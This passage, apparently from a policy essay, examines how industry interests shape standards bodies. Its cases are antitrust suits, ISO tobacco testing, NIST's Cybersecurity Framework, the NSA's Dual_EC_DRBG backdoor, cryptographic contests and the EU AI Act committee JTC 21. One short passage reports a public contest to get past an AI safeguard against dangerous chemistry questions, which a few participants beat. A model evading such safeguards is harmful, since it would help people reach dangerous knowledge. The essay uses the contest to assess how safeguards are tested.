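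John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. It said that a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. By the time Hydrolevel complained the next year, James was chairman of the subcommittee, which confirmed the meaning of the first reply.

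In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law for acts its officers committed with its apparent authority. ASME had not approved those acts or gained from them, but the court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuse.

A conflict-of-interest rule could have stopped the first reply by requiring someone with no stake in the market to answer the letter. A one-third limit on producers would not have stopped it, because the subcommittee never voted on the reply. Publishing the reply would also have helped, because Hydrolevel learned of it only from a customer. ASME began publishing its interpretations of the boiler code in the late 1970s.

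AI committees will have to answer similar questions, such as whether a new test satisfies an existing standard. The ISO/IEC Directives explicitly require a committee's chair to set aside any national position. They should just as explicitly require the chair to set aside their employer's position.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a meeting packed with one side's supporters. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that most states and many cities adopt. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the association to allow it in the 1981 edition. An expert panel agreed, but a majority at the association's annual meeting could overturn its decision.

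Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubing, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting. Some of Allied's recruits worked in divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote. Members rejected plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390. The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

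Allied argued that because governments adopted the code, it was in effect lobbying them, and that antitrust law protects lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. A company may present evidence to a standards body and argue hard for its position, but it risks liability if it fills the body with voters who share its economic interest in keeping out a competitor.

Balance on the expert panel didn't help Indian Head, because an open meeting made the final decision. A waiting period before new members could vote would have helped, and the association now lets people vote at these meetings only after about six months of membership. Making the panel's decision final would also have worked, but it would have removed a check on the panel.

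These judgments give standards bodies good reason to police their members, but Congress weakened that incentive with a 2004 law. The law lets a standards body avoid triple damages if it notifies the government of its work and follows the principles of Circular A-119. Companies that take part don't get the same protection.

Antitrust law is also a poor remedy for a standard that is too weak. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because they had lost sales. If AI developers all agreed on a cheap test that missed a serious danger, none of them would have lost business to the others, and members of the public would struggle to show the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

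### Tobacco companies and cigarette testing

ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, sets the methods laboratories use to measure tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. In the traditional method, a machine takes one small puff a minute, with the ventilation holes in the filter open. Smokers often take larger or more frequent puffs and cover the holes with their fingers or lips. They can therefore inhale far more tar than the machine measures, especially from cigarettes companies once sold as "light".

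In a 2001 article in *Tobacco Control*, Stella Bialous and Derek Yach concluded from the industry's internal documents that tobacco companies had largely determined the standards for tobacco products, mainly through CORESTA, an industry research association that supplied much of the technical work. Voting by country did little to prevent this, because industry employees were prominent in national delegations and few other organisations wanted to spend years working on standards for smoking machines. Limiting industry to one-third of committee members would have exposed the problem, but might have left some committees with too few members to do the work.

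By contrast, Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health, and advise governments to keep industry employees off the committees that set tobacco policy.

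The WHO also built a network of government, university and independent laboratories that develops test methods without the tobacco industry. Its more intense method takes larger puffs, takes twice as many, and blocks the cigarette's ventilation holes. ISO published its own intense method in 2018, but it kept its older one and did not exclude tobacco companies.

EU law kept using the older method for its limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation and others challenged this, arguing in part that the industry had helped write the standards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 5.3 does not ban all industry participation, and that participation alone did not invalidate the EU's use of the standards. A better method from an independent group could therefore replace the older one only if legislators chose it.

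### Whether exclusion could work for AI

The case for excluding tobacco companies depends on their product, which harms people even when used as intended. Most AI systems are not like this. A hospital and the company that sells it a diagnostic program both want the program to be accurate, although they may disagree about who should pay for an error. A general ban on companies would treat all such relationships as irreconcilable conflicts.

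The tobacco laboratories could also buy every cigarette they needed in a shop, whereas outside AI researchers can get similar access only to released models. Public laboratories could therefore probably write a good standard for measuring how often hiring programs make mistakes, but they would need developers' help to write one for testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

Deciding whom to exclude would also be difficult. A ban on developers alone would still let their consultants and trade associations take part, while a ban on everyone with a commercial interest would remove much of the expertise. Companies excluded from a public committee could write their own standard, and a government might prefer it because it was ready sooner.

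A narrower exclusion seems more workable. Companies could comment on every draft but not vote on how much harm a standard should tolerate. ISO couldn't easily impose this because countries cast the votes, but a national body could let its whole committee discuss a draft and then let only members with no commercial stake decide the country's position on such questions.

Those members might approve a limit that no developer could meet. To reduce this risk, the national body could require a trial on several systems before the vote and publish any company's objection alongside the trial results. Companies would still influence the decision, but only with evidence that others could check.

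## Drafting methods: lessons from NIST's cybersecurity work

Voting and membership rules determine who can approve a text, but its drafters settle much of the content before a vote. NIST has used at least three drafting methods in its cybersecurity work: open workshops, a small group of experts, and public contests in which anyone may try to break the entries.

### Open workshops: the Cybersecurity Framework

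In February 2013 President Obama gave NIST a year to write a guide to managing cyber risks for critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and water utilities. NIST couldn't make anyone follow it, so it drafted the guide with the companies it hoped would use it. The table is based on NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2013 | The president signs Executive Order 13636 |
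| 26 February | NIST asks which standards companies already use, and gets more than 270 responses |
| 3 April | First workshop, online only |
| 29–31 May | Second workshop, in Pittsburgh |
| 1 July | NIST publishes an annotated outline |
| 10–12 July | Third workshop, in San Diego |
| 28 August | NIST publishes a full draft for discussion |
| 11–13 September | Fourth workshop, near Dallas |
| 29 October | NIST opens a 45-day comment period on a revised draft, and gets more than 200 comments |
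| 14–15 November | Fifth workshop, in Raleigh |
| 12 February 2014 | NIST publishes version 1.0 |

NIST reported back to participants between workshops, so they could see how it had understood them before it wrote the next draft. NIST counts more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments. These totals probably overstate how many people took part. The two written rounds brought in roughly 500 responses, so the 15,000 must include individual points within submissions or remarks at workshops, and someone who went to all five workshops may have been counted five times.

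Companies won their biggest concession, that the framework would be voluntary, before NIST started drafting it. In 2012 the Senate blocked a cybersecurity bill that the US Chamber of Commerce opposed, even though the sponsors had already made the bill's security standards voluntary. The president then ordered only a voluntary framework.

During the drafting, participants also asked NIST to describe outcomes instead of prescribing particular controls. One outcome in the framework is that an organisation analyses suspicious events to understand an attacker's targets and methods. The framework doesn't specify software, staffing or a deadline, and refers readers to existing standards for the details. This lets a village water company and a large bank use the same guide. It also lets a company where one employee reads the logs once a week report the same outcome as a company with analysts on duty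 all night.

The workshops influenced the agenda too. NIST recalls that the second one helped it understand which topics it should avoid.

The clearest change industry obtained concerned privacy. The October draft had an appendix on protecting privacy and civil liberties in a cybersecurity programme. Companies objected strongly, partly because they found it too broad and prescriptive, according to the law firm Hunton's *NIST Releases Final Cybersecurity Framework*. Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, sent NIST an alternative text. Pearson warned against including the Fair Information Practice Principles, such as telling people what data an organisation collects about them and collecting no more than it needs. Pearson argued that the private sector had no agreed standards for applying those principles to cybersecurity, so including them would discourage companies from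 using the framework.

NIST dropped the appendix and adopted Pearson's method. IAPP's *Privacy appendix dropped from NIST framework* adds that companies had worried about their liability after a data breach. NIST may have made the right choice, since a privacy method does little good in a framework that companies refuse to use. But Pearson's argument exposes a weakness of the workshop method. Drafters who collect practices that companies already agree on will tend to leave out protections that companies haven't yet adopted. NIST didn't publish its separate Privacy Framework, also voluntary, until 2020.

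The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the framework several times. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) reported that the participants GAO surveyed were generally satisfied with NIST's approach, although the sample wasn't representative. GAO has had much more trouble finding out whether the framework improves security. The 12 organisations it interviewed for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) all used at least part of the framework and reported some improvement, but the sample was too small to show much about 16 sectors of the economy.

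Two years later, federal agencies had determined how widely organisations used the framework in only three of those sectors, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). For 11 sectors, the responsible agencies could not identify any improvements from its use. People had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but downloads don't show whether anyone improved their security.

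Some of the best figures cover 146 water utilities that the Environmental Protection Agency assessed three times. The share of the framework's activities they carried out rose from 38% to 50%. The utilities had volunteered and received technical help, and GAO gives no comparison group, so the help may explain much of the gain.

The evidence is thin partly because use of the framework is voluntary. The Treasury told GAO that it had no power to make financial companies answer questions about the framework, and as of February 2025 it still hadn't finished developing measures. The Department of Agriculture asked food and farming businesses, but many were unwilling to share the information. The Department of Defense knew more because it could check its own contracts. GAO found that in 2020 about 95% of the relevant contracts included a clause requiring suppliers to follow NIST's security requirements,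 though that figure doesn't measure whether suppliers complied.

A legal requirement doesn't guarantee good security either. The framework became mandatory for federal agencies in 2017, according to Help Net Security's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*. The government could at least check agencies' security, and a year later the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they hadn't adopted elements of the framework.

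NIST has kept the method for later versions. For version 1.1, published in 2018, NIST received 105 responses to its opening questions and more than 200 comments on two drafts, and over 1,200 people attended workshops. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, is for organisations of every kind and adds a section on governance, which includes who in management is responsible for cyber risk. A veteran of the original effort told Inside Cybersecurity that in 2013 only a few sectors had much awareness of systemic cyber threats. Participants may therefore have learned as much from the workshops as NIST did, a benefit that would be hard to measure in an audit.

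### A small group with a dominant expert: Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. If an eavesdropper can predict those numbers, even a strong cipher offers no protection. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and also intercepts other people's.

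The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve with a rule for adding points together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator starts with a secret number, *s*, and repeats these steps:

1. It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
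2. It multiplies Q by *t*, takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, removes 16 bits, and outputs the rest.
3. It returns to step 1 with *t* in place of *s*.

Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number *d*, kept it secret, and made P equal to *d* times Q. Someone who knows *d* and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point *t*Q. Multiplying this point by *d* gives *t*P, because *d* × *t*Q = *t* × *d*Q. The horizontal coordinate of *t*P is the generator's next secret number. With a little more output, the eavesdropper can tell which guess was right and then calculate every number the generator will produce.

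The NSA supplied P and Q, and the standard didn't explain how the agency had chosen them. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked another member of the drafting group where Q came from. He was told that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected generating it another way. NIST released this answer a decade later. NIST therefore had good reason to suspect a problem two years before it published the standard.

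In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a cryptography conference how the attack would work. They didn't accuse anyone, since they couldn't tell whether anybody knew *d*. That November, the security expert Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired not to use the generator at all.

NIST kept the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator in the standard. The document described how users could generate their own elliptic curve points, but a product had to use the published ones to get government certification. Some cryptographers assumed that nobody would choose the generator because it was very slow, but RSA Security had already made it the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice, and that the NSA had cited early use of the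 generator when it argued for NIST's approval. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

NIST acted only after the New York Times reported in September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*, but the evidence strongly suggests a deliberate back door.

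In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q instead of the standard one, and that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever replaced it could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

In this case an agency, not a company, distorted the standard, although a company helped it spread. The case is still relevant to industry membership because NIST had final authority throughout, yet deferred to a participant that knew more than its own staff.

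After the leaks, seven outside experts reviewed NIST's work for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. They included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. In July 2014 the committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so NIST couldn't exclude it. In 2016 NIST adopted written principles, including transparency, openness and balance, for developing cryptographic standards, and described how it would work with the NSA.

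The most useful precaution, and a much simpler one, is to derive constants by a public procedure that anyone can repeat. Cryptographers often do this so that nobody can hide a secret relationship between the constants. AI guidance also contains unexplained numbers. If a developer proposes that a model is safe when it scores below 20% on a test of laboratory knowledge, the drafters should ask where the 20% came from, who chose the questions, and how the developer's own models score.

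### Competition and public attack

NIST had used a far more open method for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for the ageing US encryption standard. The next year it accepted 15 designs, published them, and asked everyone to attack them. Rivals found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists from IBM and RSA. AES now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

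The AES contest made good use of self-interest because each entrant gained by finding faults in its rivals' designs. In a committee, competing companies can instead trade concessions until everyone can accept the text. The entrants also had to prove their claims in public, so a large company couldn't win just by sending more people to meetings.

In 2016 NIST began a similar contest for cryptographic methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers found some serious faults late in the contest. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, just after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round, two others broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's team included Microsoft and Amazon employees.

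NIST opened another contest for digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software comes from its stated source. In December 2025, NIST encouraged the public to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). The second round took 18 months (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). NIST chose the nine candidates that advanced based on public feedback and its own reviews (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature*).

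One of the nine was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve HAWK's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so losing half of them severely weakens the scheme.

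*From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic also published code for checking the result, and that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their entry. HAWK had already survived two rounds of testing, according to Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026). The contest still worked as intended, because nobody was yet relying on HAWK to protect real communications.

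Besides Anthropic, another outsider found a fault in HAWK. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate claim that HAWK had certain extra security properties. HAWK's signature verification program barely checked whether a public key was valid, so an attacker could register a specially made one.

This is close to an ideal way for an AI company to contribute to a standard. Anthropic needed no seat or vote, and nobody had to trust its motives, because other people could check the mathematics. But by Anthropic's account, the search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. A university group might struggle to pay that for each candidate, so an open contest could come to depend on companies that can afford the attacks.

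Contests also leave important decisions to officials. After attackers have eliminated the weak entries, NIST still has to weigh speed, size and confidence in the mathematics. NIST's openness was still in dispute in 2022, eight years after the outside review, when Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several entries, sued the agency for records about the NSA's role in the post-quantum contest.

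### How NIST drafts its AI guidance

NIST mostly uses workshops and public comments to draft AI guidance. Congress asked for the AI Risk Management Framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST then asked for information, held workshops and published two drafts. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations before releasing the framework in January 2023. The AI framework closely resembles the Cybersecurity Framework. It groups outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept.

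It also repeats the earlier framework's main weakness, because NIST put off deciding how to measure its effectiveness. The agency would do better to settle this with companies during drafting, while they still want something from NIST.

The Generative AI Profile drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 people. NIST's April 2024 draft listed more than 400 actions for managing 13 risks, but the final version in July listed just over 200 actions for 12 risks. The cuts may have weakened the document or just removed repetition. Readers would have to compare the two lists to find out, and NIST could help by explaining each deletion.

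NIST gathers comments on each of its "zero drafts" several times before handing the draft to a standards body. Under the original plan, set out in ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025), NIST publishes a concept paper, writes a draft based on the responses, and revises it after further rounds of comment. It takes input in writing and at listening sessions. By the time of Dunietz's presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST was working on testing and on public documentation of datasets and models, two of the four topics it had first offered.

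The pilot is supposed to speed up standards, but NIST took 16 months from its launch to publish a complete draft, on documentation. NIST finished the whole Cybersecurity Framework, begun in 2013, in 12 months. The comparison is a little unfair because NIST had a presidential deadline for the Framework and many established standards to draw on. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that this draft, too, still has to go to a standards body, where it may take years more.

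NIST puts submissions on the documentation draft, including attachments, on the public record, so anyone can see what a company asked for and check whether the next version contains it. That record ends when a standards committee starts rewriting the text. NIST could extend it by publishing a comparison of its last draft with the finished standard, as far as copyright allows.

Several other NIST drafts have been open for comment since the start of 2026.

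| Draft | Subject | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | 31 March 2026 |
| Documentation zero draft | Public information about datasets and models | 16 September 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing evaluations for a particular organisation's needs | 6 October 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | 18 December 2026 |
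| NIST SP 2400-801 | How much an AI system adds to a person's abilities | 22 February 2027 |

CAISI wrote the drafts on benchmarks and on added abilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the benchmark guide as preliminary practices for voluntary use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on a single common test. That makes sense for a hospital choosing software, but it also allows a developer to make its own assessment easy to pass.

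A charity with one AI specialist will probably have to choose one or two of these five drafts to comment on. Long comment periods help a little. NIST allowed 90 days for the draft on added abilities and 39 days for the draft on attacks, which it released on 9 November (NIST, 2026).

Comments alone also give people little chance to answer one another. Workshops make this easier, and NIST still holds them. More than 400 people attended one in May 2026 on managing AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST later published a report of the attendees' views, which included gaps in how organisations prepare for incidents. NIST could hold a similar workshop on each important draft after comments close, so that a consumer group could question a company's objection before NIST accepts it.

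Work on chemical and biological dangers has to stay partly secret, and many of the few people who know enough to do it work for developers. It therefore carries some of the same risks as the work on Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST should at least appoint an outside scientist, with no ties to any developer and access to the full material, to check every test and write a public summary of any disagreement.

### What public attack can't settle

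Inviting the public to attack a design works well in cryptography because everyone agrees on what counts as failure. Designers state how much work it should take to break their cipher, and a single attack that takes much less proves them wrong. Even people who distrust each other can therefore agree on the result.

Some claims about AI safety can be tested in the same way. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a system meant to stop its model from answering dangerous questions about chemistry. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. An institute could hold a similar contest to test a proposed safeguard, or a benchmark's resistance to cheating, before recommending either. For the most dangerous subjects, it would have to choose the attackers and keep their methods secret, which would lose much of the benefit of an open contest.

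Surviving such a contest is also weaker evidence of security for an AI system than for a cipher. AES has stayed the same since 2001, so each failed attack adds to confidence in it. But AI developers change their models every few months, so last year's failed attacks may be little evidence of this year's model's security.

No attack can show that a safety threshold is right. Suppose a model counts as acceptable under a guide if it raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to no more than 10%. Researchers can test whether a model meets that limit, and critics can show that the task was too easy or the novices too skilled. But whether people should accept 10% depends on how bad the harm would be, what benefits the model brings, and who would bear the risk.

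NIST decided which key lengths AES had to support before the contest began, so cryptographers didn't settle that question by attacking the entries. Entrants then competed to meet NIST's requirements. NIST could likewise set an AI threshold and give its reasons before it sees how any company's model scores, then let others try to break the test.

Companies would probably fight much harder over where to set an AI safety threshold than they did over the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A longer encryption key takes little extra computing time, so NIST could ask for a wide safety margin without ruining anybody's product. A stricter AI threshold could stop a developer from releasing a model it has already spent billions of dollars to build.

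## Standards with legal effect: the European AI Act

In the European Union, companies have an extra reason to fight over the wording of a standard, because meeting it can change their legal position. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to manage the systems' risks, check the training data for bias, and make the systems accurate enough for their purpose. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants, mark exams or help run a power grid.

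The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to JTC 21.

### How a committee's text gains legal effect

| Step | Who decides | Where companies come in |
|---|---|---|
| Request for standards | The European Commission | They lobby over the subjects and the deadline |
| Drafting | JTC 21's working groups, by consensus | Their employees and consultants write and edit drafts |
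| Enquiry and formal vote | National standards bodies | They sit on the national committees that settle each country's vote |
| Assessment | The Commission | They have no formal role |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | They have no formal role |
| Presumption of conformity | It follows from the citation | They use it to show that they comply |

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, in a request to CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind JTC 21. It left out ETSI, the third European standards organisation, where companies are members and can vote. EU officials reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

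Only national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC, but company employees do much of the drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told the campaign group that work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can then offer it as a starting point. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write standards.

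Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain the Act and comment on drafts but don't write the text or vote.

During the enquiry stage, the national bodies invite public comments on the draft and vote on it. They normally vote again on the revised text. A draft passes if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote support it and those supporters represent at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. A large company can join the national committee in each country where it has an office, much as it can in ISO.

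The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act. For earlier laws it used the consultancy EY to assess drafts, but EY also works for AI companies and has people on JTC 21. The Commission is using its own staff for the AI standards. It can refuse to cite a standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

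The presumption of conformity starts when a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, such as hiring and education, the provider checks its own system. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider needs an outside inspection body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. For these systems, a lenient standard could therefore weaken the test and let providers avoid outside inspection.

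### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The group instead searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people whose involvement was clear from other members' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. It also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards.

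The group found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, while 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The other 29 fit none of these categories. The group also examined three of the national committees that decide how countries vote.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
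| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches |

The JTC 21 figures come from a self-selected sample. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the search probably missed at least a quarter of the committee. The sample may include too many consultants, because they sell their expertise and have more reason than most to mention the committee on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership. The national figures are more reliable because they come from published lists.

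The Commission accepted in January 2025 that industry had a majority. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire the committee had sent them in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had all described themselves as independent, the company share would have dropped to 38%. Some consultants are independent, but others may be working for an AI company, which they don't have to disclose.

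Large companies can also have employees in several national delegations. The study found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon. One expert described people from seven countries expressing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that they "all have the same line manager". The anecdote is anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also described colleagues from one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations.

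Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of those delegations, and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, so Microsoft didn't control three votes, but its employees knew the procedure well and could choose how to present a country's view.

Organisations other than companies hold some of the important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory's study quotes no response from Microsoft, IBM or the other companies it names, which is a weakness given how much it alleges about their tactics.

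### The dispute over secrecy

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if CEN and CENELEC published each expert's employer, but their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. Even the Commission says it can't see this information, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in public access to them. The group wanted the same openness for the committee's minutes and membership.

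The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so drafts and minutes aren't law. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The legal argument has some force, and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the court hadn't ruled on such documents. But people who want to influence a standard need to see the discussion before the text is final, and releasing a list of employers would have little effect on sales.

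Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The Commission had rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, pointing out that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to adopt all of those rules, but experts could declare their employers and clients without having to leave.

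### Value judgements in technical standards

Harmonised standards have traditionally covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the AI Act is the first EU law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a program shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The women's rate is 80% of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, so this program would just meet their threshold. The AI Act has no such figure. A European standard could require 80%, 95%, or only that the company measure the gap and record it. A statistician can explain how to measure the ratio reliably, but can't determine from statistics alone whether a shortfall of 60 women is acceptable.

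The Act leaves many questions of this kind open. For example, it requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. *Standardised bias?* describes the resulting dilemma. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions itself, but if it waits for people with opposing interests to agree, it may never finish.

The Commission answers that legislators have already made the decisions and the standards only fill in technical details. Its warning to drafters against interpreting legal requirements, given in its checklist for assessing standards, supports this view. The presumption also covers only the AI Act, so a company whose hiring program follows the standard can still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

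This answer works well where the Act is specific. ISO defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, which can include profit. An expert who worked on both ISO and European standards feared that companies could use this definition to weigh people's rights against their own gains. But the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the Commission could reject the ISO approach as contrary to the law. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until the European work began.

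The answer fails where the Act uses words such as "acceptable". The Commission's checklist also requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can't easily satisfy both demands, because setting a figure means interpreting the law, and leaving it out lets each company choose its own. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to describe processes instead of outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A provider may therefore complete every required step on bias and still sell a biased system.

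### The missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission replaced its request in June, partly to match the final Act, and extended the deadline to August, which JTC 21 also missed.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC introduced the fast-track measures that led some project leaders to ask for the consensus process to be restored. The boards gave six late drafts to a small group and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry. Drafters would then deal with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

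An open enquiry is much less useful if comments can't change the text under discussion. A consumer group that found a serious gap would have to wait for the next edition, while companies could rely on the standard once the Commission had cited it. The measure also gave national bodies an awkward choice, because voting no at the enquiry became the only sure way to improve the text before publication.

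The first standard seems to have had its formal vote anyway. EN 18286 describes the quality management system that a provider must run, including procedures for testing, record-keeping and correcting faults. It went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a vote closed on 11 June 2026. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

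As of late October 2026, this was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. Most of the published standards, such as one on the skills of professional AI ethicists, don't give a presumption of conformity.

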